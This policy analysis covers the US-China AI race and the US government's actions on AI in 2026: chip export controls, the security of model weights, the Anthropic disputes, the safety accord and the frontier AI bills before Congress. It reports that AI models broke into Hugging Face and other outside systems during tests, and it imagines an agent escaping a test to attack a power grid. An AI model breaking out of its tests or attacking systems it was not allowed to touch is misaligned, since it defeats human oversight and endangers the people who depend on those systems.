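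Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had made a bolder suggestion in the *People's Daily* that February. He said it was better to slow down slightly and make superintelligence safe than to hurry towards disaster. China Daily published the interview in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the heading "Better slow than sorry". Zeng is a scientist and doesn't make policy, and he placed more of the responsibility on developed countries with advanced technology. In July, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (Zhong Yan 钟言, 2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, discussed the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face. It accepted that loss of control was increasingly seen as a real risk, but insisted that the answer was never to refuse to develop AI.

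If Chinese leaders come to believe in an intelligence explosion, they might seek an agreement or race harder. Americans who accepted the idea have responded in both ways.

### How many months behind?

In late 2026, the best Chinese models were several months behind the best publicly available American ones. More precise estimates of the gap depend on who is measuring and what they measure.

Zhou (周, 2026) argues in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that the gap keeps narrowing. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked fourth among 189 models tested by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on part of CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, beating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5.

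Chinese developers had sounded gloomier in January. At a conference in Beijing, Zhipu's founder Tang Jie said the gap might be widening, Bloomberg reported. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at no more than 20%. He said serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, leaving little for research.

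| Measure | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models 7 months behind on average, varying from 4 to 14 | Covers only models that the public can use |
| AISI's cyber tests, 2025 | Open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind, less in later tests | Covers one skill, and not only Chinese models |
| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | Kimi K3 in fourth place | A rank does not show how large the gap is |
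| CyberGym, 2026 | GLM-5.3 ahead of American models | One narrow test, which developers can prepare for |

A rough check is to compare Chinese models with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already had in mid-July. By 1 December, AISI had found that two newer OpenAI models could do things GPT-5.6 Sol could not. If the best Chinese models in December were about as good as GPT-5.6 Sol overall, they were at least four and a half months behind. The true figure may be smaller, because Moonshot released a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. Overall, the evidence suggests a gap of about four to eight months, with a good deal of uncertainty in either direction.

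That is the gap between released models. The Hugging Face break-in also involved a stronger OpenAI model that the company had not yet released. If American companies use their best models internally for three months before release, and Chinese companies release theirs at once, a five-month gap between released models means an eight-month gap between the best models each side has. The internal models matter more for an intelligence explosion because they do the research.

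Measuring the gap in months can also mislead when progress speeds up. If both countries' scores start rising twice as fast and China stays six months behind, the gap in points doubles. Analysts could then truthfully report either that China had kept pace or that it had fallen further behind, depending on whether they measured in months or points.

A test score also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. The United States has the advantage there, because it has about nine times China's AI computing power by Parrack's estimate.

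### Controlling chips

Axios wrote in June 2025 that China had talent, political will and long-term investment, but not the world's best chips. American export controls are meant to keep China from getting them. A few companies control the key steps in making advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. The United States and its allies can therefore restrict China's access to both finished chips and the equipment it needs to make its own.

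A shortage of chips slows China's own research and also limits how much use it could make of a stolen model.

American policy has changed direction repeatedly since the beginning of 2025.

| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden limits chip exports to most of the world, partly to stop chips reaching China through other countries | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Trump requires licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China | Tighter |
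| May 2025 | Trump drops Biden's worldwide limits just before companies have to comply | Looser |
| July 2025 | The administration says it will allow H20 sales after all | Looser |
| January 2026 | New rules allow sales of the much stronger H200, with limits on quantity | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences become necessary for chips in data centres that supply much computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

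The H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, so the January 2026 decision mattered much more than the one in July. In May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that Trump had agreed to sell China certain chips. He added that it would be "dumb" to sell technology that China could reverse-engineer and use to overtake the United States, according to an account published by Fudan University. According to the same account, Anthropic warned in a report that week that loopholes in the controls, overseas computing power and copying from American models could reduce China's lag to a few months. Anthropic has studied the subject closely, but it would also benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

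The November rule, which took effect on the 19th according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, addresses overseas computing power. A Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model there without importing anything. Unnamed sources told *The Business Times* that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access completely. The rule also has a drawback for the United States, because Washington can put pressure on a data centre in a friendly country during a crisis but has no such influence over Huawei chips in China.

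Smuggling weakens the controls too. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 CNAS report that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, which would have been enough for one of the largest clusters of that year. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. *Chips, spies and a lame duck* (Kuo and Kuo, 2026) discusses allegations that restricted chips reached China through Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. According to PBS News, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips.

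Even leaky controls raise prices and make it harder to assemble a large cluster. The best evidence that they work comes from Chinese sources, who have no reason to flatter the US government. Liang of DeepSeek said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that the chip bans were. Yang, in the Party magazine, and Lin, at the Beijing conference, described the same shortage two years later. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written after a visit to China's main AI conference in July, examines how Chinese developers have worked around the shortage.

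Selling China more chips would probably slow its progress towards self-reliance only a little, though the usual objection to the controls is that they will push China to make its own. Yang himself makes this argument in 红旗文稿, writing that outside pressure often stimulates innovation. The argument has some merit, since a Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's best chips has no commercial reason to help Huawei improve its own. But the government set up a national chipmaking fund in 2014, eight years before the main controls, and kept pushing domestic chips after Washington loosened the rules. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips.

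For now, domestic production is far too small to fill the gap. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's AI chips would provide about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia's that year. He expected that figure to fall to about 2% in 2027 because Nvidia was growing faster.

How much the objection matters depends largely on when the intelligence explosion comes. If export controls keep China a year behind until 2030 but give it an independent chip industry in 2033 instead of 2036, the United States would gain from them if the explosion came in 2028, but they might help China if it came in 2034. People who expect AGI soon should therefore favor the controls more than people who don't, even if they agree about everything else.

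The damage to trust is harder to dismiss. Qing Yuan lists military AI and joint risk assessment among the areas where lost trust has hindered cooperation. Beijing has an obvious interest in blaming Washington, and the two governments had little trust to lose. But if a country expects to need China's agreement to limit AI, trying to hold China back in the meantime makes that agreement harder to get.

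### Guarding weights and secrets

Chip controls cannot stop a thief from copying a model. RAND's most detailed study of such theft, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), found 38 ways to steal the weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery. It also set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a company should be able to stop.

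| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Rough budget of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers working alone | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | $10 million |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | $1 billion |

A government that believed a model would decide the balance of power would make stealing it one of its highest priorities, so the security argument calls for SL5. RAND's researchers did not think a company could reach that level without government help. The stronger protections Anthropic introduced in May 2025 were designed mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and explicitly excluded the most sophisticated states. AI may also make the attacker budgets behind RAND's security levels out of date, as the cheap break-ins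 in AISI's tests suggest, though defenders can use the same models to find vulnerabilities first.

One of Anthropic's security measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. A compressed copy of a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, takes up about 1.4 terabytes. A thief could copy that much data in about three hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. At a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take 13 days, which gives the company a much better chance of noticing. An employee could still carry the weights out on a disk, so the limit has to be combined with physical security.

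None of this protects ideas such as new training methods, which researchers can describe over dinner and take with them when they change jobs. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so methods spread quickly between the American laboratories, and a spy can steal them from any laboratory they reach.

Most of the known breaches involved secrets, not the weights of leading models. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Aschenbrenner had already described the engineer's copying method. In early 2023 a hacker read discussions of OpenAI's technology on an internal staff forum, but the public didn't learn of it until the *New York Times* reported it over a year later. But in 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that someone at a customer with early access had leaked the weights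 of one of its older models.

No public evidence shows that China has stolen the weights of a leading American model. A Chinese company with stolen weights could have matched the Americans at once, and none has. This is mildly reassuring, but an intelligence agency might keep a stolen model to itself, and the OpenAI case shows how long a break-in can stay secret.

A developer can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, it asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. A company can close such accounts, but it cannot hide the answers of a model it sells to the public. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so it would not give China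 an automated researcher that an American company kept for itself.

Better security is easier to justify than chip controls, since it also keeps dangerous models away from criminals and takes nothing from ordinary Chinese companies. Most objections are about how far it should go. The sealed, secret laboratories Aschenbrenner wanted would give foreign governments more reason to suspect the worst about the work inside. Strict vetting could also drive away people the laboratories need. The think tank MacroPolo found that, in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States.

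The United States has made the mistake of driving away Chinese scientific talent before. In 1950 it revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, on suspicion of communist sympathies. It kept him under surveillance for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led its ballistic missile program.

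## What did the US government do in 2026?

At the start of 2026, the Trump administration was removing rules on AI to help American companies outcompete Chinese ones. By December it had cut one leading developer off from federal contracts, made the same company switch off its best models for more than two weeks, and persuaded six companies to promise outside audits. Fear of AI-assisted hacking explains most of these actions, and rivalry with China helps explain why so few of them became binding rules. The idea of an intelligence explosion had little visible influence on the White House, but it appeared in a draft bill in Congress by the end of the year.

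### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The year's first big conflict was over who sets the limits on military AI. During contract negotiations in February, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), this incensed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth said that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its own use of AI, and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred the company from federal contracts. Congress created that label for suppliers through which a foreign adversary might sabotage American systems.

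Anthropic challenged the designations in court. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The same reasoning could apply to any developer that can update or restrict its model.

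The dispute was an early fight over who should command powerful AI, and had little to do with hackers, China or an intelligence explosion. The last of Aschenbrenner's premises was that an elected government should command it, not company heads. But the Pentagon was refusing limits on domestic surveillance, and Katzke and Futerman had warned about this kind of power over a country's own citizens.

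### The alarm over Mythos

Hacking became the administration's main concern in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in what officials said after that. For months before that, they had dismissed national-security worries about AI and had mostly tried to override state safety laws.

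By May the White House was considering a formal government review of new models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans, and that the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials also wanted to use Anthropic's new models, so the White House was writing guidance to help agencies get round the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, which had begun two months earlier.

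Competition with China was a reason to fix American software quickly, but also a reason to resist regulation. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official whom Klare quotes, warned that Beijing might be closer to its own Mythos than many policymakers hoped. The White House still regarded beating China as an existential priority, and many officials thought rules would slow American companies down.

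### The order of 2 June

These two concerns conflicted in the planned executive order. In late May Trump cancelled a stricter version, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still advised Trump, then got much of what he wanted, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. Testing would be voluntary, and the government would have models for at most 30 days. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

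Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. It sets out how early access should work.

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
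3. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can find and fix their weaknesses early.

The Treasury also had to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. All this work was mandatory for agencies but voluntary for companies.

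Only hacking ability counts towards the NSA's threshold. A model that could do an AI researcher's whole job would fall outside Trump's order if it were a poor hacker. Such a model is unlikely, because AISI has found that hacking ability tends to improve along with programming and autonomy. But in a 2024 memorandum, Biden had asked for tests of whether models could automate the development of other dangerous models, and Trump's order has no equivalent. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack.

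Four days later Trump issued a national security memorandum, which Klare sees as partly a response to the quarrel with Anthropic. It ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to test it rigorously. It let the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy. It also banned the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance of citizens. Anthropic had wanted more, since a ban on unlawful surveillance does not restrict lawful surveillance.

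### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic, by letter, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, the publicly available Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both models down for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

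The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials seemed to have learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Fable found minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing anything new.

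This account comes from a company that had just lost its best products, and the government may have known more than it said. But the remedy did not fit the stated problem very well, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a Russian one. Export law is designed to keep things from foreigners, so the department's use of it cut off British hospitals as well as Chinese spies.

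Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, suggested that the "pause" safety experts had long asked for might finally have come from the White House. The pause applied only to the use of two models. Foreign researchers at Anthropic lost access to them, which may have slowed the company's work, but the letter did not stop it from developing the next model. An order meant to delay an intelligence explosion would have limited the company's internal research before restricting customers' access.

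The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Customers began regaining access the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### Does a company now need permission?

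Trump's order of 2 June includes a clause, which Sacks had pushed for, that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. But the clause left the government's existing powers in place, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

In practice, a leading American company can release a model without asking the government, but it would be reckless to release one over the government's objections. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) go somewhat further in *The strongest AI bills yet*, writing that a bill requiring official approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They follow the subject closely, but the best public evidence for their view is still the single case of Fable.

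The informal system also lacks the main advantage of a licence, which is that a company knows what it has to prove to get one and can rely on it afterwards. Anthropic spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others before the launch, but still had to suspend access to the model. The policy also encourages companies to check their users' nationality, which is strange for a safety policy. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed ways to do this.

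The system also does not reach everyone. Washington could switch off Fable because it runs on computers that Anthropic controls. It could not have done the same to Moonshot's Kimi models, because anyone can download their weights.

### A new name for AI

In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that AI should have a better name, because "artificial" made it sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that on 29 September Trump ordered agencies to use the term in their letters, reports, websites and policy documents, though old rules, contracts and grants could keep their wording.

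The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, so "Super Intelligence", or SI, now covers both Claude and a program that sorts farm photographs. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress. Until there is one, the name mainly causes confusion. If a US official says that SI has arrived, a worried official in another country might take this to mean that machines surpass people at nearly everything, which is not what the US official is claiming.

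### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the same day, Trump signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control that the companies accepted.

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that it breaks into other computer systems.
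- An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people.

Public companies check their accounts in much the same way. The resemblance may not be a coincidence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who soon took charge of the government's side, used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the rules for public companies. But AI auditors have no standards as detailed as the agreed accounting standards that financial auditors use. The law can also punish financial auditors for a bad audit, while nobody has settled what a failed AI audit would mean.

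The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Vice President Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In a letter to Senate leaders two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups had argued that companies disclose only what they choose to when openness is voluntary, and that audits should be compulsory.

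The break-ins over the summer are the most likely reason for the accord. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, and the first layer of controls deals with that directly. So by September officials were worried about AI hacking without being told to, as well as about people using it to hack. The first worry is closer to the old fear of losing control, although Mascellino does not list automated AI research among the risks.

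In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials led by Clayton, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Putting an intelligence chief in charge treats AI as a security problem, though the Force's first known achievement was adding dates to the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) describes what the companies agreed to in December.

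| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee |

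A company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The last promise is only to aim for a meeting. Still, the dates make it easy to see who has broken a promise, and a company that has just watched the government shut down a competitor's product has some reason to keep its promises.

### Talking to Beijing

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in late September. Afterwards the White House announced a regular US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent had pressed for the channel in pre-summit talks, where the Americans proposed alerts about AI incidents serious enough to threaten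 national security.

It was not clear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. But if an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide within hours whether this was an accident or an attack, and an American official who could explain it quickly might prevent a reprisal. Either side could also use the channel to lie about a real attack, so it is most useful if they have already exchanged enough technical information to check some of what they hear.

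The United States and China seem to want different things from the talks. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The Trump administration has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. China has been promoting a world organisation for AI cooperation since 2025. In a discussion of global governance that November, *Qiushi* complained about export controls, which the United States treats as a separate subject.

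The White House announced that the US and Chinese leaders would both call the technology "super intelligence", but two months later *Qiushi* was still using 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, in its headlines. Xi may have accepted the new name only for talks with the Americans, or the White House may have presented a courtesy as a commitment.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, when there was talk of joint guardrails for AI, a term that could cover almost any commitment. One example is the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to give up anything it wanted. A limit on how much AI research machines may do would also be a guardrail, but it would require inspections that neither government has offered. The September agreement does not restrict either country's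 development of AI.

All this falls well short of the restraint that treaty supporters want. But the talks began while the outcome was still uncertain, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected serious talks only once the United States was clearly winning. The more immediate motive for the talks was fear that one side would mistake an accident for an attack.

### The cryptography request

In early December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the NSA. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in encryption, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and military communications. Officials urged organisations to upgrade their encryption faster, although they saw no "immediate and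 widespread threat".

OpenAI and Anthropic responded in a joint statement on 5 December but did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

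The NSA's motives are hard to read because keeping a weakness secret serves both of its jobs. Secrecy gives American organisations time to replace their encryption, and it gives the agency time to read the messages of foreigners who have not replaced theirs. The agency was in the same position around 1980, when it tried to restrict academic work on cryptography, then settled for asking researchers to submit their papers voluntarily before publication.

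This request came closer than anything else the government did in 2026 to what Aschenbrenner described. AI had made a discovery that could affect the balance between states, and an intelligence agency wanted to move the work to a small group it could watch. But it was only a request, it covered one branch of mathematics, and the companies did not simply agree to it.

### What Congress proposed

On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the discussion draft behind the bill was only seven weeks old, which is very fast for Congress. The alarm in September led to many more proposals. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that even Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce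 Committee, said he supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue.

Anthropic's own draft bill leaked in October. The company had complained in June that the government lacked a fair and transparent process for blocking unsafe models. Under its draft, officials would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent to block a release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop. Anthropic's experience with Fable gave it good reason to want a judge involved, but a court that has to wait until a catastrophe is imminent may well act too late.

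By early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, give the government power to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The table is based on Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
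| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Power to block a model | The commerce secretary can stop a release that seems unacceptably dangerous | No advanced model comes out without approval | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| Limits on automated AI research | The regulator can cap the growth of AI abilities, or the resources behind it, and require human oversight | None aimed directly at it | None aimed directly at it |

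Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also let CAISI cap the growth of models' abilities or of research inputs such as chips. A cap on inputs would be much easier to enforce, because an inspector can count the chips a company devotes to research but cannot measure the growth of a model's abilities nearly as precisely.

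The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three with support from both parties, because Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, backs it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasized this support when the sponsors published their outline on 19 November. The revised FRONTIER Act, by contrast, had lost Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

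Timing is the bill's biggest problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. Even if it became law in January 2027, the limits on automated research would not start until July 2028, whereas the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Unfinished bills also expire when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control Congress, but they will still need the signature of President Trump, who thinks companies should police themselves.

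A fourth proposal, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, goes much further. It would forbid anyone to build superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and make it American policy to seek the same ban worldwide. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which is closer to AGI and might cover some models already on sale. If the bill became law, agencies that now call all AI "Super Intelligence" would have to explain to the public which systems were banned.

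### How far this was "The Project"

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the government would have some form of AGI programme by 2027 or 2028, so the deadline has not passed. The table compares each part of his forecast with the situation in December 2026.

| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Position in December 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Officials suddenly stop playing AI down and treat it as an emergency | They changed course within weeks of Mythos, but over hacking | Partly right |
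| Elected leaders, not company heads, control the most powerful models | The government can force a model offline, but companies decide what to build | Partly right |
| The leading laboratories merge into a joint effort | They compete, and share some promises about audits | No sign of it |
| A few hundred core researchers move to a secure site | The NSA asked for a small team in one field of research | Hardly begun |
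| Congress pays for the chips and power | Companies and their investors pay | Wrong so far |
| Allies join an American-led coalition | The June directive shut out allies and rivals alike | Wrong so far |
| The United States settles with China from a position of victory | The two began talking with the contest undecided | Happened early and in a weak form |

He was right that Washington would not leave the most powerful models entirely to private companies, and that a shock would change officials' minds faster than argument had. But he thought the government would step in to win a race to superintelligence, and in 2026 it mostly stepped in to stop people, and later AI agents, from breaking into computers. To do that, it needs to test the laboratories' products and be able to withdraw them, but it has no particular need to own the laboratories.

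The government's methods were harder to foresee. Aschenbrenner imagined a grand bargain with money from Congress. Officials instead improvised with a label meant for untrustworthy suppliers and a law meant for exports, then asked companies to hire auditors. Their worst dispute was with Anthropic, whose chief executive shares much of Aschenbrenner's view of China but wanted a say in how the US military used AI.

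These tools could still lead to something like the Project. Aschenbrenner wrote that the laboratories would "voluntarily" merge, implying pressure, and this looks plausible now that the government can take away a company's best models in an evening by sending a letter. But Anthropic got its models back within three weeks, and it says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Aschenbrenner wanted the best models inside guarded sites. To do this now, a government would have to take them away from those customers and justify the losses to investors who had paid for the data centres.
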